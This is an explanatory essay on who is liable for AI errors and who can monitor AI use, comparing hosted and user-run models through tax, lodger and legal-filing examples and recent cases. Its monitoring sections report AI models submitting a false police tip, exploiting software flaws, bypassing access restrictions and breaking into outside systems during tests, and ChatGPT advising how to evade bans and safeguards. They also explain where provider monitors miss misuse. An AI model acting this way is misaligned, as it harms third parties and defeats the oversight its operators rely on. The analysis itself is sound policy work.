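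Oversight seems to depend less on whether anyone can see what users do than on whether users can copy the product and whether it comes from a central supplier. Nobody sees a person use a home HIV test, but the FDA could ensure that every kit on sale was accurate, because users cannot make their own. File sharers were easier to see, since anyone who joined the network could note their addresses, yet copyright owners could not stop them. The supplier's importance is clearest in the comparison between Napster and Grokster. Their users wanted the same songs and could copy them equally easily, but only in Napster's case could a court stop searches by acting against one company. Three cases are too few to say how much each feature contributes. The Sony ruling also shows that a central supplier helps oversight only if the law lets someone act against it.

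Hosted AI resembles streaming because the provider can change the service for everyone overnight. If a household that rents out a room does its tax return with a hosted chatbot instead of an accountant, a regulator can still order the chatbot's provider to correct a wrong answer about rent.

A downloaded open-weight model is closer to Grokster's program, and its use can be harder to detect. Investigators found file sharers because they had to connect to strangers, whereas a model on a laptop needs no connection. The authorities may still see what the user does with the answers. For example, a tax agency can audit a household's return whichever tool produced it, but no agency has a similar opportunity when a model's advice leads someone to ignore a symptom.

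A phone's built-in model is user-run, but the phone is what Zittrain calls a tethered device, because its manufacturer can change the model through a system update, as EchoStar could have changed its recorders. For most people, this kind of user-run AI would therefore still involve a supplier, even though no company handles their requests.

Compulsory car insurance would be hard to copy for AI, whether hosted or run at home. Massachusetts could enforce it because an uninsured owner got no number plate, and police could spot a car without one. Insurers could also base their prices on many similar crashes. A company hosting an AI could refuse service to uninsured users, but nobody can check a model on a home computer. Insurers would also have little experience of the harm a household's agent might do to other people, which could range from a deleted email to a loss far larger than the household's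 savings.

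## Who is liable when the user does the work

A household that replaces its accountant with AI loses someone it could sue over a mistake in its tax return. If it uses an AI agent, people the agent harms may also have reason to sue the household. Under current law, users usually pay for their own mistakes. The law is much less settled on who pays when a user's agent harms someone else, and the answer depends partly on whether a company runs the model.

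### Four kinds of legal claim

A person is liable in negligence if they owed someone a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. Courts readily find a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but they are much less willing to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, such as a tax penalty.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, who must meet the standard of a competent member of the profession. The duty to a client usually covers financial loss, because clients often pay professionals to help them avoid it.

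Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof that they were careless. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, its design is unreasonably dangerous, or it lacks adequate warnings. Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss.

The law of agency covers people who act for others. The person an agent acts for, called the principal, must honour contracts the agent makes with the principal's authority. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense because it is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

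### One mistake in four arrangements

Suppose the household that rents out a room lives in the United States, where rent is tax-free if the owners rent out their home for fewer than 15 days a year. Whoever prepares the tax return wrongly applies this rule to the room, which the household rents out all year. Two years later the tax agency demands $5,000 in unpaid tax, a 20 percent penalty of $1,000, and $600 in interest.

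The household always owed the $5,000, so the mistake did not cause that debt. State courts disagree about whether the interest counts as a loss, because the household had the use of the money in the meantime. The household's loss is therefore between $1,000 and $1,600, plus the cost of correcting the return. If the mistake had been a missed deduction, the overpaid tax would be a loss, but American taxpayers generally have three years to claim it back.

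If an accountant makes a mistake on a household's tax return, the household can sue for malpractice or breach of contract. It has to prove that a competent accountant would not have made the mistake and that the mistake caused its loss. Many accountants have insurance that would pay. The household may also avoid a tax penalty if it gave a competent adviser all the facts and relied on the advice in good faith.

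None of this changes if the accountant used AI, wherever the model ran. The accountant might try to recover the money from the AI company, but the client does not have to pursue that company. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published details of how they trained and tested their models. According to VentureBeat, professionals would remain liable to their clients, and the protection would not extend to non-professional use. A developer could therefore be protected from a lawsuit when an accountant uses its model but not when a household does.

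A household that used a hosted chatbot is in a weaker position. The US Tax Court has repeatedly refused to accept reliance on tax software as an excuse for errors. The household's contract with the chatbot's provider entitles it to use the tool but doesn't guarantee a correct return. OpenAI's US consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $240. European and British consumer law can override some such limits.

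A company can choose to promise more. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, promises to pay any penalty and interest caused by an error in the program's calculations. A client could hope to recover the same charges from an accountant, but Intuit's promise does not cover a user who typed in the wrong number of days.

A household that ran an open-weight model on its own laptop has no service contract with anyone, and open licences usually disclaim all warranties, so the household almost certainly has to pay the penalty itself.

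| Arrangement | Whom the household can sue | What it must prove | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | The accountant | Incompetent work that caused the loss | The accountant or an insurer |
| Accountant using AI | The accountant | The same | The same, unless the insurance policy excludes AI |
| Household with a hosted chatbot | The provider, mainly for breach of contract or misleading claims | A broken promise or a false claim that caused the loss | The provider, often only up to a limit |
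| Household with its own model | Perhaps the developer, with little prospect of success | A duty to protect it from financial loss, which courts rarely find | The household |

Users have a stronger claim when bad advice causes physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a user who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. A court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the delay and whether the user should have seen a doctor anyway. But because the harm is physical, the rules against recovering purely financial loss do not bar his claim. Product liability is therefore likely to matter more for medical self-service than for tax or most legal work.

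### Whether a chatbot is a product

Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have usually classified software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. They have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a system for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

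*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an important departure. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

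It would be hard to separate design from ideas in a chatbot that gives advice. Its statement that rent on a room is tax-free looks like information, while its failure to ask how many days the household rented out the room looks more like a design fault. Both could come from the same training.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts can adapt existing law to these cases. For example, they could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants, because in many US states they must show that a safer design was available to prove a design defect, but only that the product departed from its intended design to prove a manufacturing defect. Herbosch also compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts already have to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

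The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would settle the classification by applying product liability to AI systems. People claiming a design defect would normally have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, according to Congress.wiki's copy of the bill. The bill would also bar companies from waiving users' rights or unreasonably limiting liability by contract, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A $240 liability limit might then no longer protect a provider.

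State governments can sue without waiting for an injured user to sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. A claim that a company misled the public depends on what the company told people, so a court may not need to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Such a claim is harder to bring against a developer that posted a file online with a warning that people use it at their own risk.

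The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so the directive covers both hosted and user-run AI. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

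The directive would not help the household with its tax penalty, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. The household might have a claim if an agent deleted its family photographs while tidying the tax folder.

The directive also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea under the old rules to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a painful reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's provider could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. An injured user could reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper's fixed text, is software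 that generates each answer, and that the directive expressly covers software.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue for negligence in cases involving AI, including for financial loss where national law allows it. Once a claimant had shown that the defendant broke certain duties, a court could have presumed that this caused the AI system's harmful output. For private users, the presumption would have applied mainly if they had interfered with how the system operated. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on national law, which is fairly open to them in France but mostly not in Germany.

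### When the user's AI harms someone else

Herbosch analyses people who choose to use AI separately from people affected by someone else's use of it, because only the users can decide how much to trust it.

A federal court in Chicago is considering a case of the second kind. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in March, Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits with the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any right to sue over it again. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts the insurer's version of what followed. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had, and she fired her lawyers. The insurer then faced two lawsuits and more than 60 filings that it says ChatGPT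 wrote, including one with an invented citation.

Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, not Dela Torre. It claims that OpenAI induced her to break the settlement, helped her abuse the courts, and practised law without a licence. To succeed on the first claim, it must prove that a valid contract existed, that OpenAI knew of it and intentionally induced a breach without justification, and that the breach followed and caused a loss.

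Knowledge and intent are the hardest parts of the case. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the law requires. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model, monitors conversations and is responsible for its tool. It also cites OpenAI's account of a security incident, in which the company described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The case was still pending in October.

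The argument about knowledge depends on OpenAI having hosted the model. If Dela Torre had used an open-weight model on her own computer, its developer would never have received the settlement agreement or her questions, and Nippon Life could have tried to recover its legal costs only from her.

Such disputes could become common. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. In *Nippon Life*, a person read the chatbot's output and decided to file it, but an agent can cause harm that nobody decided on.

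Suppose a household's AI agent, while collecting rent records for the tax return, emails the lodger's bank details to a stranger, who steals $8,000 from the lodger. The lodger can sue the household for negligence but must show that it was careless. The household may reply that its duty of care does not cover purely financial loss, although the letting agreement may give the lodger another basis for a claim. The lodger has no contract with the AI company, and the company can point out that it neither chose the task nor gave the agent access to the emails.

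### Proposals for harm by agents

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts warn existing US law may not cover agents that act against their users' wishes. The main proposals differ over who should pay and whether the victim has to prove fault.

The simplest rule is to make users liable when they are careless. A user decides which accounts an agent can open and whether it needs approval before it acts, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages sensible choices. But careful users' agents will also cause harm. Under one common test, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the household's agent has one chance in 1,000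 of causing the $8,000 theft in a year, the expected harm is $8. Reading every email before the agent sends it might take an hour a year, and most people value an hour at more than $8. On this test the household was not negligent, so the lodger bears the whole loss.

Strict liability would make someone pay without proof of carelessness, as the law often does with owners of dangerous animals. If the household were strictly liable, the lodger could recover the $8,000. But a household cannot pay for a very large loss, so it also has less reason to prevent one. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage, and its owner has $20,000. The expected harm is $1,000, but the owner's expected loss is only $20, so precautions that cost more than $20 may not seem worthwhile.

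A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would instead put strict liability on the developers of the most advanced models and exempt end users. Developers could not use a model's autonomous or unexpected behavior as a defense. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help the lodger.

A third option is to treat the provider as the agent's employer. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2023) argues for making corporations responsible for algorithms much as they are for employees. A provider has some of an employer's control, since it can retrain the model, change its instructions or shut it down, and it earns money from the work. But the household also gives the agent orders, and does so for its own benefit. Some proposals would tie the agent more closely to its user. Senator Mark Warner wants agents to operate like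 fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. If an agent had to put the household's interests first, it would be odd to hold only the provider responsible for what the agent does on the household's behalf.

Several proposals in Congress would put liability directly on developers, who can improve a model for everyone at once and, if they are large, can pay damages. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making both operators and developers liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should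 be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). None of these proposals is law.

The best objection to developer liability is that it gives the person who sets the agent's permissions less reason to be careful. A developer does not know that a household has given an agent access to its lodger's bank details. The word "unintended" also does not make clear whose intention counts. If the household told the agent to send the records to everyone who needed them, it might have meant to send the email, but not to that recipient. Making both parties liable, as Hawley and Murphy propose for hacking, gives each a reason to be careful, but a court then has to divide the loss between them.

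The next table shows who would owe the lodger $8,000 if the household had been reasonably careful.

| Rule | Hosted model | User-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| User liable for negligence | Nobody | Nobody |
| User strictly liable | The household | The household |
| Provider treated as employer | The provider | Nobody, since there is no provider |
| Developer liable for unintended actions | The developer | The developer, if the lodger can identify it and enforce a judgment |

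The provider and the developer of a hosted closed model are usually the same company, so the choice between the last two rules makes little difference to the lodger. With a user-run model, the lodger may get money under one rule and nothing under the other.

### When the user runs the model

A user who downloads a model often has no contract with its developer except a licence that excludes liability. That licence does not bind a third party such as a lodger, who never agreed to it, but the lodger would need a basis in general law to make the developer pay.

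The injured person may also be unable to recover damages from the developer. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and even if a US court ruled against one, a household's lodger would struggle to collect the money in China. The EU directive lets people who cannot sue a foreign manufacturer sue an importer or the manufacturer's European representative instead, but a household that downloads a model directly from the internet may have dealt with neither.

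The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who shares a small agent program, but it does not automatically protect a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Many open-weight models may not count as free and open-source software, for instance because their licences restrict their use. If a company puts a volunteer's program into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the program's defects, but the volunteer is not.

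Users can also change a model's weights, for instance by training it further on old tax returns. If the changed model makes a mistake, the developer can argue that the original did not have the defect. Under the EU directive, a business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability. The AI LEAD Act would go further, since it counts people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer who substantially modifies a system could be liable as a developer. A household that retrained its own tax model might then take on the liability of a software company without the company's money or lawyers.

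The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill takes the opposite approach. For five years, a developer that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions. This would give the developer a strong reason to consider misuse before release, while it still controls the weights. It might also persuade developers to stop releasing weights, since they would earn nothing from most copies and could not withdraw them.

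A court can order a provider to hand over stored conversations, but a household that runs its own agent may have switched off its logs or deleted them before anyone thought of suing. Without them, the lodger may be unable to show whether the agent misread a sensible instruction or followed a careless one. Testing the agent can be easier, though. If the household still has the same model file and settings, an expert can run the task again many times to see how often the mistake occurs, whereas a provider may have replaced a hosted model long before the trial.

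The owner of the computer can usually be identified. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers AI that keeps operating after losing its link to an owner. If the software is on a machine that only one person uses, Fagan would assign it to that person. If it is untraceable and on a large cloud company's servers, Fagan would generally give ownership to whoever first takes control of it. That may help bring an abandoned agent under control, but few people would volunteer to own one if ownership exposed them to a lawsuit.

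### Insurance

If households cannot pay for the harm their agents do, governments could require them to buy liability insurance, as most do with drivers. Suppose a million households each have one chance in 1,000 a year of causing an $8,000 loss. An insurer covering all of them can expect 1,000 claims a year, or $8 million in total, so each household would pay $8 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs and profit.

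That price assumes the accidents are independent. If they are, the insurer will almost always face between 900 and 1,100 claims a year, and can plan for them. But many agents use the same model, so they can fail together. Suppose each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update makes every agent send out bank details at once. The average cost is still $8 million a year, but in a year when that happened, the insurer would owe $8 billion. Hosting makes this problem worse, because hosted models update for every user at once. People who run their own models update them at different times, if at all, although copies of the same weights share the same faults.

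Concern about such losses helps explain why some insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. If an accountant's policy had such an exclusion, a client could still win a malpractice case over an AI error, but the accountant might have to pay without an insurer's help. Other companies, including Armilla and Munich Re, sell cover specifically for AI failures, mainly to businesses.

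Household insurance covers only some of the losses an agent can cause. A standard American homeowner's policy covers accidental injury to other people and damage to their property, often with a limit of $100,000 or more, but it excludes business activities. It might cover a fire that an agent caused through a smart heater. It probably would not cover the lodger's stolen $8,000, because that is a financial loss. It also would not cover the household's own tax penalty, because liability insurance pays for harm to others.

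For hosted AI, the easiest solution would be for the provider to buy one insurance policy for all its users and add the cost to the subscription. An extra $8 a year would raise a $240 yearly subscription by about 3 percent. People who run their own models could still go uninsured. Even if they bought a policy, the insurer would have difficulty enforcing any condition about safe settings without the logs that many of them want to keep private.

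A compensation fund could pay victims instead. Haykel calls such no-fault schemes a "net" because they pay without a finding of blame. Britain already has the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance and which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. If one agent in 100 ran on a user's own model and carried the same $8 of expected harm, a levy on the other 99 to cover it would cost about eight cents a year each. That is a small amount to pay to compensate victims who would otherwise get nothing, although subscribers could reasonably object to paying for risks that other people chose. The fund would become much more expensive if user-run agents became common, and one very large loss could exhaust it.

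## Who can see what the AI is used for

To monitor how AI is used, someone has to be able to see a request, link it to a person, notice a pattern across many requests or users, and act before the harm happens. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. A provider may store millions of conversations that no employee has read, and it may know a user only by an email address that took a minute to create.

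An accountant who prepares a household's tax return sees its papers, can ask why the rent is missing from them, and in Britain must report suspected money laundering. A household that does its own return with AI loses this outside check as well as the accountant's advice. Whether anyone else provides the check depends largely on who runs the model and where.

### What each party can see

| Observer | Hosted model | User's model on a rented server | User's model at home |
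|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, answers, account and payment details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud company | Little about individual users, if the provider rents its servers | Who pays and how hard the machine works; the contents too, if it looks and the user has not encrypted them | Nothing |
| Device maker | In some cases, which apps the user has | The same | The same, plus any usage reports the user agrees to send |
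| Website that an agent visits | What the agent does there, and an internet address | The same | The same |
| State | What it can obtain from the provider | What it can obtain from the server company | The computer, if it seizes it |

The provider of a hosted model normally receives everything the user types, because the model can't answer without it. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) sorted the information available to providers into the request, the response, the data produced while processing them, and details such as the time and the customer's internet address. They wrote about services such as face recognition, which companies sold to other businesses before ChatGPT existed, but the list fits chatbots well. They also pointed out that providers already do some monitoring, because they count requests to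 bill for them.

A company that rents out servers could often inspect a customer's disk, but it has no ready-made file of conversations and usually promises not to look. The guardrails in a phone's built-in model can block a request without the manufacturer learning that anyone made it.

A website can record what an agent does on the site, but not what the user asked the agent to do. If a household's agent looks up local rents on one site and then files a form on another, each site has a record of only its own part of the job. The internet address in that record may trace back to the household or, if the agent browses from a provider's computers, to the provider. The site usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent filled in the form.

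The state directly sees little of what people use AI for, apart from results such as tax returns. It can order a provider to hand over an account's history, or search a family's laptop with a warrant. A provider can quickly look for patterns across a million accounts, but the state cannot do the same across laptops it has not seized.

### How providers monitor

The first layer of monitoring is usually a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer for signs of prohibited use, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is fast enough to block an answer before the user sees it. It can miss harmful use because it often judges a single conversation, and many harmful requests look ordinary. For example, a fraudster and a nervous customer might both ask for help with a letter about a bank account.

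Providers therefore also review whole accounts. Software or staff combine several flagged conversations with the payment details and any other accounts that seem to belong to the same person. This can show that someone has written the same bank letter 400 times. Javadi and colleagues proposed similar signals for business customers. For example, a very high rate of face-recognition requests might mean that a customer was watching a whole population. They stressed that such a signal shows only possible misuse, which someone still has to investigate.

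A third method, used by the Clio system that Anthropic described in 2024, looks for patterns without having staff read individual chats. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few users, and staff read summaries of the remaining groups. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam with similarly worded prompts. Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also hides a single user who is planning something unusual.

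If a review finds misuse, the provider can warn the user, close the account or tell the police. But it has reasons not to monitor closely. Javadi and colleagues noted that customers may object to monitoring, and that monitoring may expose the provider to more liability. If the provider sees a threat and does nothing, people can ask why.

### What OpenAI saw of two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes in unusual detail monitoring that at least partly worked. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently run from Russia and the other from Iran.

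The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees wrote much of its published material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content.

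Those reports covered pay, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians controlled the center rather than merely watching it or working for it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). A social media platform that saw only the finished propaganda could not have learned this.

OpenAI had more trouble linking the accounts to named people. It does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators hid their location with VPNs. OpenAI could still tell from other evidence, including prompts in Russian, that they were probably there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the evidence suggested a connection to Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the Wagner mercenary group, but OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. Although a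 provider can close an account without knowing who owns it, a prosecutor needs to identify the person.

Investigators also had to look outside the chats to find the wider pattern. In an earlier case, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators followed a set of AI-generated social media posts to the website of a supposed expert institute. They found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked there were copied from elsewhere. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models.

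Each provider also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that one group moved between models, and that OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its own findings. If the group had moved to a model on its own computers, OpenAI would have had no second report to compare with its own evidence.

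Acting in time was the weakest part of this oversight. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign ran for about 15 months. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the Russian group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply. The government had to deny it. Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 and the Iranian campaign's 4, and that few earlier campaigns had scored above 2.

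The operators lost their accounts in the bans, but they kept their staff and their contacts at news outlets, and they could still use other models. OpenAI also passed information to the authorities, which may matter more. Its reports cover only the campaigns it found, so outsiders cannot use them to work out what share of such campaigns it catches.

### Records that nobody noticed

Hosting a model gives the provider records of how it is used, but those records are useful only if someone looks at them. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description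 of the killer.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. The police site marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

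Few observers will be better placed than Anthropic was here to see what an AI was used for. It had written the instructions, was running the model, and could read the transcript without violating any customer's privacy. The police site also had a record, but it didn't show that an AI had sent the tip.

Besides the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

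Some of the difficulty comes from the volume of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious set of events, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a batch that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that batch in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

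Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or just under 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Providers can therefore search far more text than any staff could read. But Anthropic ran this search only after it knew what kind of incident to look for.

### Tumbler Ridge

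In a Canadian case in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of them died at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later found that the shooter had opened a second account.

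The company had seen the messages and had enough information to act on, but it made the wrong decision about whom to tell. The ban may also have made monitoring harder, since it closed the account that reviewers had already examined and left the user free to open another. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), citing an investigation by the journalist Mark Follman for the magazine Mother Jones, says that ChatGPT gave tips on avoiding another ban. Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) adds that, according to the investigation, the chatbot advised presenting violent scenarios as fiction to get past its safeguards, but notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources.

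OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it would no longer require a user to specify a target, method and time before it considered a referral to the police. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, and said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, and accuses the company of not delivering the promised reforms.

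A lower threshold for calling the police can lead to more reports on harmless people than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a billion users, ten of whom will carry out an attack this year. Its classifier flags nine of the ten, but also one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 100,000 harmless people. If human reviewers then clear 99 percent of the harmless people and none of the attackers, the police still receive about 1,000 reports on harmless people along with nine on attackers. Some of the thousand will be novelists, and others will be teenagers in distress, for whom a police visit could go badly.

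Preventing nine attacks might well justify that. But the calculation shows why reviewers want some sign of a real plan, and why a company that sets its reporting threshold in response to the last disaster will probably report many more people than it needs to.

The lawsuits could also have the unintended effect of discouraging monitoring. British Columbia's case depends on OpenAI having flagged the account. A provider that kept no records would have had no flag to ignore, and if the shooter had run a model on a home computer, no company could have warned anyone. A legal duty to report what monitoring finds therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor, since otherwise providers can comply most easily by monitoring less.

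### The price of being watched

Stored conversations can also reach people the user never expected to read them. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted to search its records for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but until the requirement ended that September it kept them, including any in which a household had entered its bank interest.

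The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The people who wrote them were not parties to the case. Removing names helps, but someone who describes a rented room, two employers and a dispute with a neighbor may still be recognizable to anyone who knows their street.

A provider can also go out of business. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Many of its users had told the app's invented characters things they would not have told a friend, and in bankruptcy a company's data is an asset that creditors want to sell. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that the attorneys general had objected to the sale. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says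 user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

A privacy promise therefore lasts only as long as the company that made it. People can reduce this risk by deleting their chats after each use, and providers can reduce it by keeping logs for 30 days instead of five years. But OpenAI needed to see many months of activity to understand the Russian campaign, and a 30-day limit would have removed much of the evidence.

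### Whether a chat deserves the protection of a diary

Some people object to monitoring even when the provider behaves well. They argue that people now think with these tools, much as they used to think on paper, and that nobody should read a person's thoughts just to check for dangerous ones. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes a stronger claim, that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind. The legal scholar Neil Richards makes a more practical argument in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), that people avoid reading and writing about unpopular ideas when they know someone is watching, so surveillance does harm even if the watcher never acts.

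Jonathon Penney (2016) found some evidence of that effect: views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, even though reading them is legal. Someone with a frightening symptom or violent thoughts might similarly avoid asking a chatbot for help because an employee could read the question.

The main reply to the diary comparison is that writing down a violent fantasy doesn't make someone more able to carry it out, whereas a chatbot can supply a plan or correct a mistake in one. In that respect, using a chatbot is more like talking to an expert, and the law protects the privacy of such conversations only up to a point. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.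 The privacy of a diary is also limited, since the police can read one if they have a warrant.

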